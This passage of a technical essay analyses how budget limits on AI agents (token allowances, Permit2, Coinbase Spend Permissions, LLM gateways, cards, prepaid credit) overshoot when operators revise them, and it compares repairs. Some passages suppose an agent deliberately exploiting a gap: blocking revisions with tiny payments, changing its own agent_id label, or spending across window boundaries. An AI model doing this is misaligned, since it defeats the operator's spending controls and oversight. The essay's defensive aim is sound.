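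An agent can also overspend by accident. OpenZeppelin's documentation warns that someone may use both the old and the new allowance through "unfortunate transaction ordering". If a change to the allowance is pending for one minute, an agent that makes one payment a day at a random time has about a 1 in 1,440 chance of paying during that minute, while an agent that pays every ten seconds will make about six payments.

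Accidental overruns are usually smaller than N + M. Suppose the agent has spent 30 of an original allowance of 100, and the operator wants to lower its total limit to 50, so she approves the remaining 20. Before the change takes effect, the agent makes a routine payment of 10. It has now spent 40 and can spend another 20, for a total of 60. That is 10 more than she intended but well below the old limit.

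If she were instead raising the total limit from 100 to 120, she would approve 90, and the same payment of 10 would let the agent reach 130, which exceeds both limits. In general, the agent's possible total is the new limit plus whatever it spends while the revision is pending. Any spending during that wait lets the agent exceed both limits after a raise, whereas after a cut it must spend more than the size of the cut to be able to exceed the old limit. An agent that has already used up its allowance can't spend while a raise is pending, so it is safer to top up an agent after it runs out than shortly before.

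An overrun is also harder to catch when the agent has unfinished purchases. In Vladimirov and Khovratovich's attack, the spender has to take the second amount before the owner notices the first transfer. An agent that retries refused payments may take it in time without planning to exceed its limit, because its next attempt succeeds as soon as the new allowance takes effect.

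## Which repairs to token allowances work, and what does each cost?

In the earlier example, the operator lowers an agent's allowance from 100 tokens to 50, intending it to spend no more than 50 in total. The agent has spent nothing when she sends the revision, but may have spent 0, 30, 60 or 100 tokens by the time it takes effect. For each case, the table shows the most the agent can spend in total if the operator doesn't retry a failed change.

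| Method | 0 spent first | 30 spent first | 60 spent first | 100 spent first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Overwrite the allowance with 50 | 50 | 80 | 110 | 150 |
| Set it to zero, then to 50 without checking | 50 | 80 | 110 | 150 |
| Set it to zero, then to 50 minus what the agent spent | 50 | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Compare-and-set from 100 to 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Decrease by 50, stopping at zero | 50 | 50 | 60 | 100 |
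| Decrease by 50, failing if less than 50 is left | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Cumulative accounting with a limit of 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 100 |

No repair can do better than the bottom row, because no contract can take back tokens that the agent spent before the revision took effect. Setting the allowance to zero first works as well, but only if the operator can find out how much the agent spent.

Some developers have turned the zero-first advice into a rule. MiniMeToken's contract, which Rahimian and colleagues examine, rejects any change from one non-zero allowance to another. If an operator tries to cut an agent's allowance from 100 to 50 without first setting it to zero, the contract rejects the change as long as the agent has any allowance left. It accepts the change only if the agent has already spent all 100, because the allowance is then zero. That is the most damaging case, since the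 agent can then spend another 50, for a total of 150.

The same rule can obstruct legitimate programs. Cantina's *Coinbase*, a security review of software related to Coinbase's Spend Permissions, describes how the Spend Permissions contract sets an exact token allowance before each transfer. With USDT and similar tokens, this step fails if part of an earlier allowance remains, which would block all further payments in that token until someone cleared the leftover amount. Cantina rated the risk low because a customer would have to create the leftover allowance deliberately. Coinbase did not change the contract.

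A better public log would help more than the rule does. Vladimirov and Khovratovich proposed in *ERC20 API* that the approval event include the old allowance as well as the new one. If an operator cut an allowance of 100 to 0 and the log showed a change from 40 to 0, the operator would know that the agent had already spent 60. A change from 0 to 0 would mean it had spent everything. The paper also proposed that the transfer event name the spender. Contracts would probably have to keep logging the current events too, so that existing software still worked.

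### Comparing before changing

With compare-and-set, the contract writes 50 only if the allowance is still 100. If the agent has spent anything in the meantime, the old allowance stays in force.

The total can't exceed 100, so this passes the second test. But any payment changes the remaining allowance, so a busy agent can keep blocking attempts to reduce it. Suppose a revision takes a minute to arrive and the agent pays at random times. If the agent averages one payment a minute, each attempt has about a 37% chance of success, so the operator will need about three attempts on average. At six payments a minute, the chance is about 1 in 400, so an operator who tries once a minute will need almost seven hours on average. By then, the agent may well have spent the whole 100.

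An agent could also do this on purpose. The smallest unit of USDC is a millionth, so a payment of 0.000001 USDC is enough to change the allowance and make the comparison fail. The payment would have to go through before each revision, and the agent would have to pay a transaction fee every time, but it could keep nearly all of its old allowance.

When retrying, the operator has to account for what the agent has already spent. If the agent has spent 30 and has 70 left, changing 70 to 50 lets its total spending reach 80. To keep the total to 50, she has to change 70 to 20.

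She may not notice that she needs to retry. The version of the function that *ERC20 API* proposed returns "false" when the comparison fails, instead of making the whole transaction fail. Ethereum's transaction receipts show whether a transaction failed, but not what a function returned. A refused revision would therefore look like a successful transaction, except that the approval event would be missing.

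The comparison can also succeed when it shouldn't. Suppose the agent spends 30, and a colleague then tops up its allowance from 70 to 100. The operator's revision, which applies only if the allowance is 100, then sets it to 50, so the agent can spend 80 in total. Programmers call this an ABA problem, because the value goes from A to B and back to A between the two readings. A version number that rises with every change would catch it.

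Compare-and-set works better when it checks a number that the agent can't change. If a contract stores the limit separately from the spent total, the operator can lower the limit to 50 on the condition that it is still 100. The agent's payments don't affect that comparison, so the change fails only if someone else has revised the limit. Compare-and-set then prevents administrators from overwriting each other's changes, and the contract uses the spent total to keep the agent within the limit.

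### Changing an allowance by a given amount

MonolithDAO's token contract added one function to raise an allowance by a given amount and another to lower it. Rahimian and colleagues report that OpenZeppelin adopted both. To raise a limit from 100 to 120, the operator adds 20. The agent can then take 120 in total, whether or not it had already taken the original 100.

The operator doesn't need to know how much the agent has spent, because taking 50 off the remaining allowance also takes 50 off the total limit. But the contract doesn't store the total limit, so if she loses track of it, she can't work out how much to add or subtract.

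A cut to an allowance can be larger than what remains. If the agent has spent 60 of its 100 tokens, a decrease of 50 would leave it with minus 10, but an allowance can't be negative. OpenZeppelin's early function, `decreaseApproval`, set the allowance to zero in this case, while the later `decreaseAllowance` failed and left the remaining 40 in place. Failing is worse for an operator in a hurry. If she tries to cut the agent off by subtracting the full 100, a single small payment by the agent beforehand makes the cut fail. Overwriting the allowance with zero can't fail in this way.

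Stopping at zero gives the best possible result for a single cut, but it can let the agent overspend if a raise follows. If the agent has spent 60 of its 100 and the operator cuts the limit by 50, the remaining allowance drops from 40 to zero, and the contract doesn't record the other 10 of the cut. If she later adds 50 to restore the old limit, the agent can spend a total of 110, although she never meant to allow more than 100. If the decrease failed instead and she didn't notice, adding 50 to the remaining 40 would let the total reach 150.

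OpenZeppelin removed the functions for increasing and decreasing an allowance in 2023 because existing applications still call `approve`, and so gain nothing from them, and because wallets may not recognise them well enough to warn users who are about to sign away tokens. Neither reason concerns whether the functions prevent the N + M overrun. Only the increase function is useful to a phisher. The decrease function wasn't dangerous in itself, and removing it took away a way to cut an allowance, although developers can still add it to their own tokens.

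### Why cumulative accounting works

A contract that uses cumulative accounting stores the current limit, L, and the total spent so far, S. It allows a payment of p only if S + p is at most L, and it adds p to S in the same atomic operation. A revision changes L but not S.

Under these rules, the agent's total spending, S, can never exceed the largest limit the operator has ever set. If S is zero, it can't exceed any limit. Otherwise, some payment was the last to raise S. The contract would have refused that payment if it took S above the limit in force at the time, and S has not risen since. S is therefore no more than a limit the operator once set, so it can't exceed the largest one.

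By contrast, if the contract stores only the remaining allowance and the operator sets it to L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ in turn, the agent can spend as much as L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ in total.

The difference is large even when the operator doesn't mean to change anything. If she sets an allowance of 100 ten times, perhaps because a script resends it every hour, an agent can spend 1,000 under overwriting but only 100 under cumulative accounting.

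Cumulative accounting also passes the first test, because once the new limit is in force, the contract rejects any payment that would take the total above it. This method doesn't protect the operator from her own mistakes. If she types 5,000 instead of 50 and corrects it a minute later, the largest limit ever set is still 5,000, and the agent may have spent that much. The proof also holds only if S carries over through every revision. If a system resets S to zero whenever the operator replaces a grant, the agent can again spend the sum of the limits.

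### Fitting a repair into the ERC-20 standard

Wallets and applications expect ERC-20 functions to behave in a certain way, so token developers can't choose a method from the table on its results alone. Rahimian and colleagues therefore judged repairs by seven criteria. Four restate the standard: `approve` takes a new allowance, not an adjustment; it overwrites the old allowance; a transfer of zero tokens counts as an ordinary transfer; and a spender may draw on its allowance repeatedly. They added that spending the original allowance is always legitimate, that a repair mustn't rely on new functions or new versions of old ones, and that it must remove every race condition.

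They applied these criteria to ten proposals, most of them from developers on the code-sharing site GitHub.

| Proposal | Does it prevent N + M? | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet software sets zero first | No | It can't always tell who spent the tokens |
| The contract requires zero first (MiniMeToken) | No | It can't tell why the allowance is zero |
| Leave out `approve` and `transferFrom` | Yes | Applications that need them stop working |
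| Approve only trusted spenders | Sometimes | The owner has to judge each spender |
| Add increase and decrease functions (MonolithDAO) | Yes, when applications use them | Existing applications still call `approve` |
| Add a compare-and-set function, `safeApprove` | Yes, when applications use it | Existing applications don't know about it |
| Add a compare-and-set version of `approve` | Yes, when applications use it | Existing applications don't know about it |
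| Move to a new token standard | Depends on the standard | Existing tokens can't easily move |
| Block new approvals after any transfer | Yes | It also blocks legitimate approvals |
| Store the original and remaining allowance | No | Both are zero after the attack |

Rahimian and colleagues' verdict on `safeApprove` seems too generous. It works if the operator uses it to change the allowance directly from 100 to 50. But they describe her first setting the allowance to zero with the ordinary `approve`, then setting the new amount with `safeApprove`. In that case, `safeApprove` checks only that the allowance is zero, which is true even if the agent has just taken the 100, so the agent can still take 150 in total.

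The proposal to block approvals after a transfer would be especially bad for agents. The contract sets a flag when a spender moves any tokens, then blocks any new non-zero allowance for that spender. After one small payment, an agent could never receive another allowance from the same account. Clearing the flag whenever the operator sets the allowance to zero would fix this but bring back the race.

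None of the ten existing repairs met all the criteria, so Rahimian and colleagues designed two more. Both keep a running total of the tokens each spender has taken.

One repair changes `approve`. If the operator approves M when the spender has already taken T, the contract sets the remaining allowance to M − T, or to zero if T is larger than M. A spender that takes 100 just before a raise to 120 can therefore take 20 more, and one that takes 100 just before a cut to 10 can take nothing more. The repair's code handles raises and cuts separately, but both calculations are equivalent to this formula.

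On an Ethereum test network, this design used more *gas*, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation and storage, than a standard token. Creating the contract took 25% more gas, calling `approve` took 4% more, and calling `transferFrom` took 47% more (64,705 units instead of 44,019).

An agent that makes many payments would probably pay much less than 47% extra on most of them. The extra 20,686 units of gas are close to the 20,000 that Ethereum charges for changing a stored number from zero, which suggests that the 47% figure comes from a spender's first transfer. Changing a nonzero number costs about 5,000, so later transfers should cost nearer 13% extra.

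The design doesn't meet the standard, under which `approve` overwrites the allowance with the amount the caller gives. Here, the operator can approve 120 and the contract can record 20. Rahimian and colleagues argue that no secure `approve` can meet the standard. Suppose the spender takes N just before an approval of M takes effect. If the contract records M, the spender can take M more. If it rejects the approval, the spender may never be able to get another allowance, because ordinary earlier spending would also cause a rejection. The only other choice is to record a number other than M, which would violate the standard.

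The argument holds because an ordinary `approve` call contains only the spender's address and the new amount, which don't show whether the operator knew about the earlier spending. Compare-and-set provides that information by adding a third item to the call, but existing applications would not send that item.

Their other design leaves `approve` alone and changes `transferFrom` to use cumulative accounting. The allowance becomes a lifetime limit, and the contract rejects any transfer that would take the spender's running total above it. If the spender takes 100 before the owner cuts the allowance to 70, the contract still records an allowance of 70, but the spender can take nothing more. A transfer uses about 37% more gas than with a standard token.

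Rahimian and colleagues' claim that this fully meets the standard is debatable, because the standard's `allowance` function is supposed to return the amount a spender may still withdraw. In the last example, the recorded allowance is 70 although the spender can withdraw nothing. An application that relied on that number would attempt a transfer and fail.

### When the operator means "50 more"

A lifetime limit suits an operator who means 50 in total. If she means 50 more, she has to add the earlier spending herself.

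If she types 50 when the agent has already spent 30, it can spend only 20 more, and if it has already spent 60, it can spend nothing more. This mistake is safer than the opposite one because the agent stops too early instead of spending too much. But it may be hard to diagnose, because the approval succeeds and the log shows a new allowance of 50.

Existing software would make this mistake constantly, because many applications ask for exactly the amount they need before each purchase. With a lifetime limit, an application can approve 10 tokens and spend them. When it approves another 10 for its next purchase, the contract rejects the transfer because the spender has already used 10. Approving a different amount for the next purchase fails too, because the earlier spending pushes the total above the new approval.

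Coinbase's Spend Permissions contract would have this problem because, according to Cantina, it sets an exact allowance before each transfer. Its first payment from an account would go through, but every later payment in that token would fail. Rahimian and colleagues tested their design by sending tokens between standard wallets, which wouldn't reveal the fault. The fault also affects their modified `approve`, because that function subtracts earlier spending too.

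Cumulative accounting in a token has a much bigger drawback than the extra gas, because it changes the meaning of a call that other programs already use. Developers can add it only to new tokens, and Rahimian and colleagues cite a count of 168,092 existing ERC-20 tokens.

A separate contract avoids both difficulties. The owner lets this contract move her tokens, and it sets a limit on how much each spender may take. It can work with existing tokens and have its own rules for revisions.

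### Permits and Permit2

Permit2, developed by the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap, is a separate contract of this kind. An owner approves Permit2 to move a token and then gives individual spenders their own allowances inside it. Uniswap's *Allowance Transfer* describes these as time-bounded allowances, which the owner can set directly or by signing a permit.

The code documentation, *AllowanceTransfer*, lists the three things that Permit2 stores for each allowance: an amount, an expiry date and a *nonce*, which is a number that makes each signed permit usable only once. Permit2 doesn't store the total spent, so if an agent takes 100 and the operator's new approval of 50 then takes effect, the agent can take another 50, as it can with an ordinary token.

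The nonce puts permits in order, but it doesn't detect spending, and it can leave an old permit usable after the operator lowers an allowance. Suppose she signs a permit for 100, which the agent keeps without submitting, and then approves 50 directly. According to *AllowanceTransfer*, a direct approval leaves the nonce unchanged, so the permit for 100 is still valid if its deadline hasn't passed. The agent can spend the 50, submit the permit and spend 100 more, without any race. Permit2 has a function that cancels unused nonces, and an operator who has signed permits needs to use it when she lowers an allowance.

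Expiry is more useful for withdrawing authority. Ordinary token permits usually set a deadline only for submitting the permit, so the allowance it creates can last indefinitely. Permit2 also puts an expiry date on the allowance.

But an expiry date doesn't limit how much an agent can spend before then. PancakeSwap's *How to revoke Permit2 approval*, a guide from another exchange, gives an example of an allowance that expires in June 2025 but is set to the largest amount Permit2 can store, so the date is the only real limit. Smaller allowances can also add up. If an operator gives an agent a new allowance of 100 every hour, and each one expires after an hour, the agent can spend 1,000 in ten hours. The operator may want an hourly limit, but it doesn't cap total spending at 100.

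### Coinbase's Spend Permissions

Coinbase's Spend Permissions come closer to cumulative accounting. Each permission names an account, a spender, a token, a start and end date, and an allowance for each period, such as 100 USDC a month. The contract compares a record of the *accumulated spend* in the current period with the allowance, according to *Spend Permissions*, the developer reference from Base, a blockchain network that Coinbase created.

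This stops a spender from exceeding the allowance of an unchanged permission. But the reference lists no function for editing that allowance, so an operator who wants a lower limit has to revoke the old permission and approve a new one. The effect of the new limit then depends on whether earlier spending counts against it.

Each permission probably has its own spending count, which starts at zero. The contract identifies a permission by a *hash*, a kind of fingerprint computed from all the permission's fields, so a new allowance produces a new hash. The functions that report spending cover one permission at a time. Base also describes a field called a salt, whose only purpose is to distinguish permissions that are otherwise identical.

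The wallet maker MetaMask describes a similar system more explicitly in *Allowance exceeded*. MetaMask's contracts track cumulative spending under the hash of each delegation, its name for a grant. If a new limit changes the hash, the contracts have no earlier spending recorded under the new hash.

If Coinbase's contract works in the same way, an agent can again spend up to the sum of the old and new limits. Suppose an agent has spent 60 of its 100 USDC for the month, and the operator decides to lower the limit to 50. If she replaces the permission before the agent spends any more, the agent can spend another 50 that month, for a total of 110. If the agent spends its remaining 40 first, the total can reach 150. If she approves the new permission but forgets to revoke the old one, the total can reach 150 even if the agent doesn't spend the 40 before the change.

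The operator can revoke the old permission and approve the new one in a single batch of calls. Coinbase's introduction for developers, *Spend Permissions* (2024), says that an account can include a revocation in such a batch. The agent is then never left with both permissions or with neither, but it can still spend the old allowance just before the batch arrives.

To prevent that, the batch would have to depend on how much the agent has spent. The `revoke` function in Base's reference takes only the permission as input, and the reference lists no function that replaces a permission only if spending matches an expected amount, though the deployed contract may have one. Any program can read the accumulated spend, so an operator could also add a call to a small contract that reads it and fails if it is too high. This would work only if one failed call undoes the whole batch.

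That condition needn't require an exact match. Suppose the agent has spent 30 and the operator wants to limit its total to 50 for the month. She could approve a new permission for 10, on the condition that the agent has spent no more than 40 when the batch runs. The agent can spend up to 10 before then without making the batch fail, and if the batch succeeds, the total can't exceed 50. If the agent spends more than 10, the batch fails and the old permission stays in force, as with compare-and-set. A wider margin makes success more likely but may leave the agent with less to spend.

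When stopping the agent matters more than keeping it working, the operator should revoke the permission first and calculate afterward. Setting an ordinary token allowance to zero overwrites the amount that was left. With a revoked permission, the amount spent should still be available, because according to Base, the function that reports the current period's spending doesn't check whether the permission is still valid. If the agent has spent 30, the operator can approve one permission for 20 that lasts until the end of the month and another for 50 a month that starts afterward. If it has spent 60, she needs only the second. This gives the same totals as the bottom row of the table, but it requires a second transaction and briefly interrupts the agent.

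A contract could make this unnecessary by keeping one spending total for each combination of account, spender and token, so that a new permission would start from the amount already spent. But the same spender may have two separate permissions, perhaps for two subscriptions, and payments for one would then use up the other's allowance. Giving each permission an identifier that stays the same through every revision would keep the subscriptions separate and still carry over the amount spent.

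## How do budgets, cards and prepaid credit overshoot when a limit changes?

A token contract checks the limit against a known payment amount, but software that pays for an agent's language-model calls usually has to check before the price is known, because the price depends on how much text the model produces. Many companies send these calls through a *model gateway*, a service that passes requests to model providers and adds up what they cost. The simplest gateways read the total spent so far, compare it with the limit, send the call, and add its cost to the total only when the answer comes back.

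Suppose an agent has spent $90 of a $100 limit and sends ten calls at once, each costing $8. The gateway reads $90 for each call. Even if it could predict the cost, it would approve all ten, because each call by itself would bring the total to only $98. Spending ends at $170. Programmers call this fault *check-then-act*.

Suppose a gateway with a spending limit of L approves n calls, each costing c, before it records any of them. If it checks that the recorded total plus each call's predicted cost is within L, that total can be at most L − c when it approves the calls, so the overshoot is at most (n − 1)c. For ten $8 calls, that is $72. If the gateway checks only that the recorded total is below L, the overshoot can be close to nc, and even a single call can exceed the limit.

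Neither overshoot depends on the limit L, so lowering L doesn't reduce it. An agent that has spent $2 of a $10 limit can send ten $8 calls at once and reach $82. Lowering the limit during the burst may not stop new calls either. If the operator lowers the limit from $100 to $98 while ten $8 calls are running, the gateway still records only $90 of spending and can approve another $8 call, although the running calls already put the agent on course for $170.

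Several gateways come with a warning that usage can exceed a limit. Cloudflare's *Spend limits* explains that its gateway records a call's cost after the call finishes, so a burst of simultaneous calls can briefly exceed the limit. The code of liter-llm, an open-source library, describes its "hard" limit as best-effort for the same reason. Apache APISIX, an open-source gateway, comes with a warning that its token counter doesn't reserve any tokens for the answer before the gateway sends the prompt.

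Vercel, which hosts web applications, calls its budgets soft caps. According to its *AI Gateway Budgets and Spend Limits*, the call that crosses the limit still completes, so spending can end up "slightly over". "Slightly" is fair for an agent that makes one call at a time, but if many calls start before the gateway records the first, they can all pass the same check and push spending further over the limit.

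Tests that make payments one at a time can miss this fault. *The check-then-act race condition hiding in most "AI agent spend gate" designs* (2026), a post about spend-control code from a product called Valta, describes an agent trying to spend $2 four times against a $6 limit. The code correctly allows the first three payments and rejects the fourth. But the agent makes these payments one after another, and the post says the code has no atomic step that both checks the limit and reserves the money, so four simultaneous payments could all pass.

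There is little evidence of actual losses. *Your LLM gateway will silently overspend your budget and bypass your guardrails* is an undated summary of bug reports about the open-source gateway LiteLLM. It claims that LiteLLM read and wrote its budget counters without synchronisation, so one update could erase another. The gateway warnings describe possible failures, but don't measure how often they happen or how much they cost.

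### Reserving the cost before the call

The repair is to make a reservation before sending the call:

1. Estimate the most the call could cost.
2. In one atomic step, check that the spent total, all current reservations and the new estimate together stay within the limit, and reserve the estimate.
3. Send the call.
4. When the true cost arrives, add it to the spent total and remove the reservation, again in one atomic step.

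LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* describes this procedure, which the gateway now uses by default. With $90 spent, the first $8 call brings spending and reservations to $98, and the gateway refuses the other nine. If the first call costs only $2, the gateway releases the other $6 and can accept another $8 call.

If no call costs more than its estimate, step 4 never increases the sum of spending and reservations. That sum therefore stays within the largest limit the operator has set, as total spending does under cumulative accounting.

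High estimates block useful work. LiteLLM bases its estimate on the maximum answer length in the request or, if there is none, on the model's configured limit, but most answers are much shorter. If every call reserves $8 but typically costs $1, an agent with a $100 budget can run only 12 calls at a time, although it could probably afford far more.

If the estimates are too low, spending overshoots again. Hadrian's *Budget Enforcement*, the documentation of another gateway, gives a default reservation of $0.10 per request. If ten simultaneous calls cost $0.50 each, the gateway has reserved $1 for $5 of spending. For limits on tokens per minute, LiteLLM suggests an estimate around the 95th percentile of past answers, which about one answer in twenty will exceed. Such an estimate is reasonable for controlling traffic but can't guarantee a ceiling on spending.

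Some requests give no usable estimate of their cost. A *batch job* is a large set of prompts that the provider processes together, and the request to start one contains only a reference to the file that holds them. LiteLLM releases its reservation once the provider responds to the submission, and records the cost when the batch finishes. If an operator sets a new limit based on the spent total while a large batch is running, that total may leave out most of what the agent has spent.

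The recorded spending total can also be wrong. LiteLLM keeps its running totals in Redis, a fast in-memory database. If Redis restarts from an old copy, the total may be too low, and the agent can keep spending past its limit. A stricter setting also checks the main database, where the total may be a few seconds old, and refuses requests if it can't verify the total in either place. LiteLLM leaves this setting off by default to reduce the load on the database. Without a database, LiteLLM doesn't enforce its overall budget and only logs a warning at startup.

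### Lowering the limit below what is already reserved

Suppose an agent has a $100 limit, has spent $40 and has another $50 reserved for calls in progress. The operator lowers the limit to $60. The gateway should refuse new reservations, because spending and reservations already come to $90. The final total depends on what it does with the $50:

| Treatment of the reservations | Most the agent can spend in total |
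|---|---:|
| Honour all of them | $90 |
| Cancel those for calls not yet sent, when $30 worth have already gone out | $70 |
| Delete them all but let the calls run | $110 |

Deleting the reservations is the worst choice, because the total can exceed both limits. The gateway calculates that $20 is left and approves $20 of new work, while the old calls still cost $50. This could happen by accident if editing a budget creates a new record that includes the amount spent but not the reservations.

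Honouring the reservations keeps the total below the old limit, so it passes the second test. It fails the first because calls outside the new limit can still commit after it takes effect. The excess may be small or zero, since each reservation is an upper estimate. If the $50 of reserved calls cost only $15, the total is $55.

Cancelling comes closer to what the operator asked for, but the gateway has to track which calls it has sent. It can mark each reservation as "sent" just before it sends the call, and cancel only unmarked reservations. Both steps must be atomic, or the gateway may cancel a reservation just as its call leaves. The gateway also needn't cancel every reservation. If the $50 consists of five $10 reservations and none of the calls has gone out, it can keep two and still hold the total to $60.

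Honouring the reservations seems reasonable for quick, cheap model calls, because cancelling might waste work the agent has already paid for. The operator has more to gain from cancelling purchases or long, expensive jobs.

LiteLLM applies a team member's new budget from their next request and counts earlier spending against it. In its example, someone who has spent $500 without a budget gets one of $100, and the gateway rejects their next request. LiteLLM also offers temporary increases, such as an extra $25 until a chosen time, which end automatically. If the member has spent the extra money by then, they can't spend more until the budget renews or someone raises it or resets their recorded spending.

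Other changes take effect after a delay. LiteLLM caches the default budget for its users' customers for 60 seconds, so an edit can take up to a minute to apply. A new team or project budget at Vercel takes effect within a few minutes.

Editing a Vercel budget preserves the count of what the agent has already spent in the current period, and so does deleting the budget and creating it again. But Vercel's default budgets, which cover every project, API key or team member without a budget of its own, count spending only from the moment they take effect. In Vercel's example, $10,000 of earlier spending on a key doesn't count toward a new $40 default. If an operator deletes a key's exhausted $100 budget and then introduces a $40 default, the key can apparently spend a total of $140 in the same period.

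### Crashes, retries and duplicate requests

Without reservations, a program that crashes after a call but before recording the cost leaves the spent total too low. *Your AI Agent Budget Check Has a Race Condition* gives this as one reason Mavashev built a budget service for agents. With reservations, a crash leaves the money reserved, so the agent can't use it even if the call never went out.

LiteLLM acknowledges that leftover reservations can block requests that the budget should allow. Its temporary workaround is to turn reservations off, which can get a blocked agent working again. But LiteLLM warns that simultaneous requests can then exceed the limit, which is the problem reservations were meant to prevent.

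Letting reservations expire can cause overspending too. Suppose an agent has spent $90 and reserved $8 for a call when its program crashes. The reservation expires ten minutes later, so the record shows $90 spent and nothing reserved. If the provider processed the call, the true total is $98. Another $8 call then passes the check and brings the total to $106. Releasing the reservation is safe only if the gateway can confirm that the call never went out, or the provider confirms that it didn't charge for it.

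Mavashev's sample code releases the reservation after any error, which would include a timeout, when the provider may already have done the work. A reader's comment on the Valta post warns that if nobody knows whether a payment went through, releasing its reservation or retrying it can be dangerous.

Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the request, with its outcome marked unknown, until the service that received it can report what happened. Meanwhile, the money isn't available for anything else. Withdrawing the grant blocks a retry but doesn't show whether the original request succeeded. An operator who lowers a limit should therefore count the $8 as spent while the outcome is unknown.

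Retries need an identifier that stays the same across attempts. If the gateway receives a second reservation request with the same identifier, it should return the existing reservation instead of creating another. The provider has to recognise the identifier too, or it may charge for both attempts while the gateway counts only one. In Mavashev's example, the identifier is tied to the step of the task, not the wording of the request. This helps when an agent rephrases a request after a timeout, but not when it abandons the step and tries something else.

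Messages that report a finished call can also arrive twice. Suppose an agent has two calls running, each with $8 reserved, and the gateway receives two copies of the message that the first call has finished. If the gateway subtracts $8 from the reserved total each time, it also frees the money reserved for the second call, which is still running. The gateway needs to record which reservations it has already settled.

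### Card holds and late totals

Card payments also set money aside before the final charge, but the seller determines the final amount. When an agent pays by card, the seller requests an *authorisation*, and the card issuer approves it and holds the money. The seller later *captures* (collects) the payment. The payment company Stripe notes in *Issuing authorizations*, a guide to its card-issuing service, that the amount isn't final until capture.

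The seller may be able to collect more than the card issuer approved, which Stripe's *Capture more than the authorized amount on a payment* calls *overcapture*. *Overcapture a payment*, a guide from the payment company Checkout.com (updated May 2026), says this is common where the price can change after the order, as with taxi rides, grocery deliveries and restaurant tips. The seller doesn't need further authorisation for the extra amount, so the issuer can't check it against the card's limit.

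Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard cap how much a seller can collect above the authorised amount. In an example from Stripe's *Migrate to the latest flexible payment scenarios*, a seller with an authorisation for 1,000 units can collect up to 1,200. If an agent with a $100 limit makes four $25 purchases and every seller collects 20% more, the agent spends $120. To keep spending within $100, an operator would have to set the limit at about $83, or lower if the agent uses sellers with a higher cap. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* confirms that later tips and fees can push a card past its spending limit.

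A lower limit may not affect purchases that the card issuer has already authorised. A seller can usually wait up to seven days to capture a payment, and Stripe lets some sellers extend that to 30 days, for example for hotel stays. If an operator lowers a card's limit from $100 to $60, sellers may still collect $100 or more for earlier purchases weeks later. If the issuer can no longer refuse a capture, the purchase was committed when the issuer authorised it, and a later change to the limit can't stop it.

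Stripe also warns that its spending totals are best-effort and may be up to 30 seconds behind. That delay would rarely matter for a person with a card, but an agent that has spent $90 of its $100 limit and pays $8 every three seconds could make ten more purchases in that time and reach $170, as in the gateway example.

A limit on each purchase avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a running total. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* offers cards that stop working after one use. An operator could issue one card per purchase, each with its own maximum, and stop issuing cards when the maximums add up to the budget. To lower the budget, she would cancel unused cards. Some overspending would remain because sellers would still have the right to collect more.

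The same service lets the operator's own software approve or decline each transaction in real time. That software can keep an atomic total of what it has approved instead of relying on Stripe's delayed total. Stripe applies its own spending controls first, so the operator's software decides only on purchases that pass them.

When an operator replaces a card, Stripe counts spending on the old card toward the new card's limits, and a limit on a cardholder covers all of that person's cards. Replacing an agent's card because someone may have copied its number therefore doesn't reset the agent's budget.

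### Prepaid credit

With prepaid credit, the balance is the limit. Vercel's *How Do I Set a Budget* says that requests stop when a team's prepaid balance reaches zero. It also recommends writing down every setting that can refill the balance or move charges to an account with a model provider. If the balance automatically refills to $100 whenever it runs out, an operator who meant to cap spending at $100 has not capped the total.

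Calls paid for with the customer's own provider key don't count toward any Vercel budget. If an agent has access to such a key, lowering its Vercel budget may just move its spending to that key.

Prepaid credit still needs reservations. A gateway that deducts the cost after each answer can approve ten calls against a balance that covers only one, and the balance then falls below zero. The contract between the customer and the provider determines who bears the loss.

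### Limits that renew

Many limits reset every day or month. Under such a *fixed window*, an agent with a $100 daily limit can spend $100 just before midnight and another $100 just after. Stripe, LiteLLM and Vercel all reset daily limits at midnight UTC, which is 4 or 5 p.m. in California, so an agent there could use up two daily limits in one afternoon.

A *rolling window* adds up the past 24 hours of spending at every payment, as Coinbase's caps do. This prevents the double spending because the service approves the last payment in any 24-hour period only if it and all the earlier ones in that period are together within the limit at that moment. Spending in any 24 hours therefore can't exceed the largest limit in force during that time.

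The two kinds of window also differ when the operator lowers a limit. Suppose an agent spends $100 at 23:59 and its limit drops to $60 at midnight. With a fixed window it can spend another $60 at once, for a total of $160 in a few minutes. With a rolling window it can spend nothing until 23:59 the next day.

Cloudflare lets customers choose between fixed and rolling windows. A rolling window takes more resources to run, because the service has to remember the time and amount of each recent payment instead of a single total. Combining fixed windows of different lengths takes fewer resources and still limits overspending. LiteLLM, for example, allows limits of $10 a day and $100 a month on the same key. Adding an hourly limit of $1 to the $10 daily limit would cap the agent's spending in the few minutes around midnight at $2.

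Some of LiteLLM's budgets for individual models begin when the first successful request finishes, instead of at midnight. An agent can still start a window with a cheap request, spend the rest of its limit just before the window closes, and then spend the full limit again in the next one.

Renewing a limit is a kind of revision, because it resets the spent total to zero while calls may be running. If the service also deletes those calls' reservations, it repeats the mistake in the table above. A call that starts at 23:59 and ends at 00:05 has to count toward one day or the other, and either works as long as the money stays reserved until the call finishes.

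According to LiteLLM's release notes for version 1.84.4, one series of releases had a bug in the program that renewed budgets. The program reset the spent total to zero too early, then failed to complete the renewal for keys that customers had created in the dashboard. Each run left a brief period in which the agent could exceed its budget.

### One limit for several agents

Separate limits can't enforce a combined one, which is why Zhou and Zhang's two helpers bought two items instead of one. If five agents may each spend $50, together they may spend $250, even if the payment service checks every agent carefully. Zhou and Zhang note that a valid credential doesn't show whether another agent has already spent the money. The service needs a shared record of the grant, the amount still available and the requests whose outcomes are unknown.

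They also suggest recording which version of the grant authorised each operation. After lowering a shared limit, an operator could use this record to find the reservations that agents made under the old limit and decide which to honour.

Administrators can easily set separate limits when they intend a combined one. On Vercel, a default limit of $50 per key gives each key its own $50. Cloudflare's gateway can apply one budget to all agents or a separate budget to each value of a label, such as `agent_id`. If the agent's own software supplies that label, an agent that changes it could get a new budget. A label from the login system is safer, and Cloudflare can automatically add an authenticated user's identity to each request.

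Vercel lets operators set budgets for a project and for the whole team. A call must pass every budget that applies to it, so a $1 call from a project counts toward both. Lowering either budget can stop the agent. If such a system reserves money for calls, it must reserve it in all the applicable budgets or in none. Otherwise, a call blocked by the team's budget could leave money reserved in the project's.

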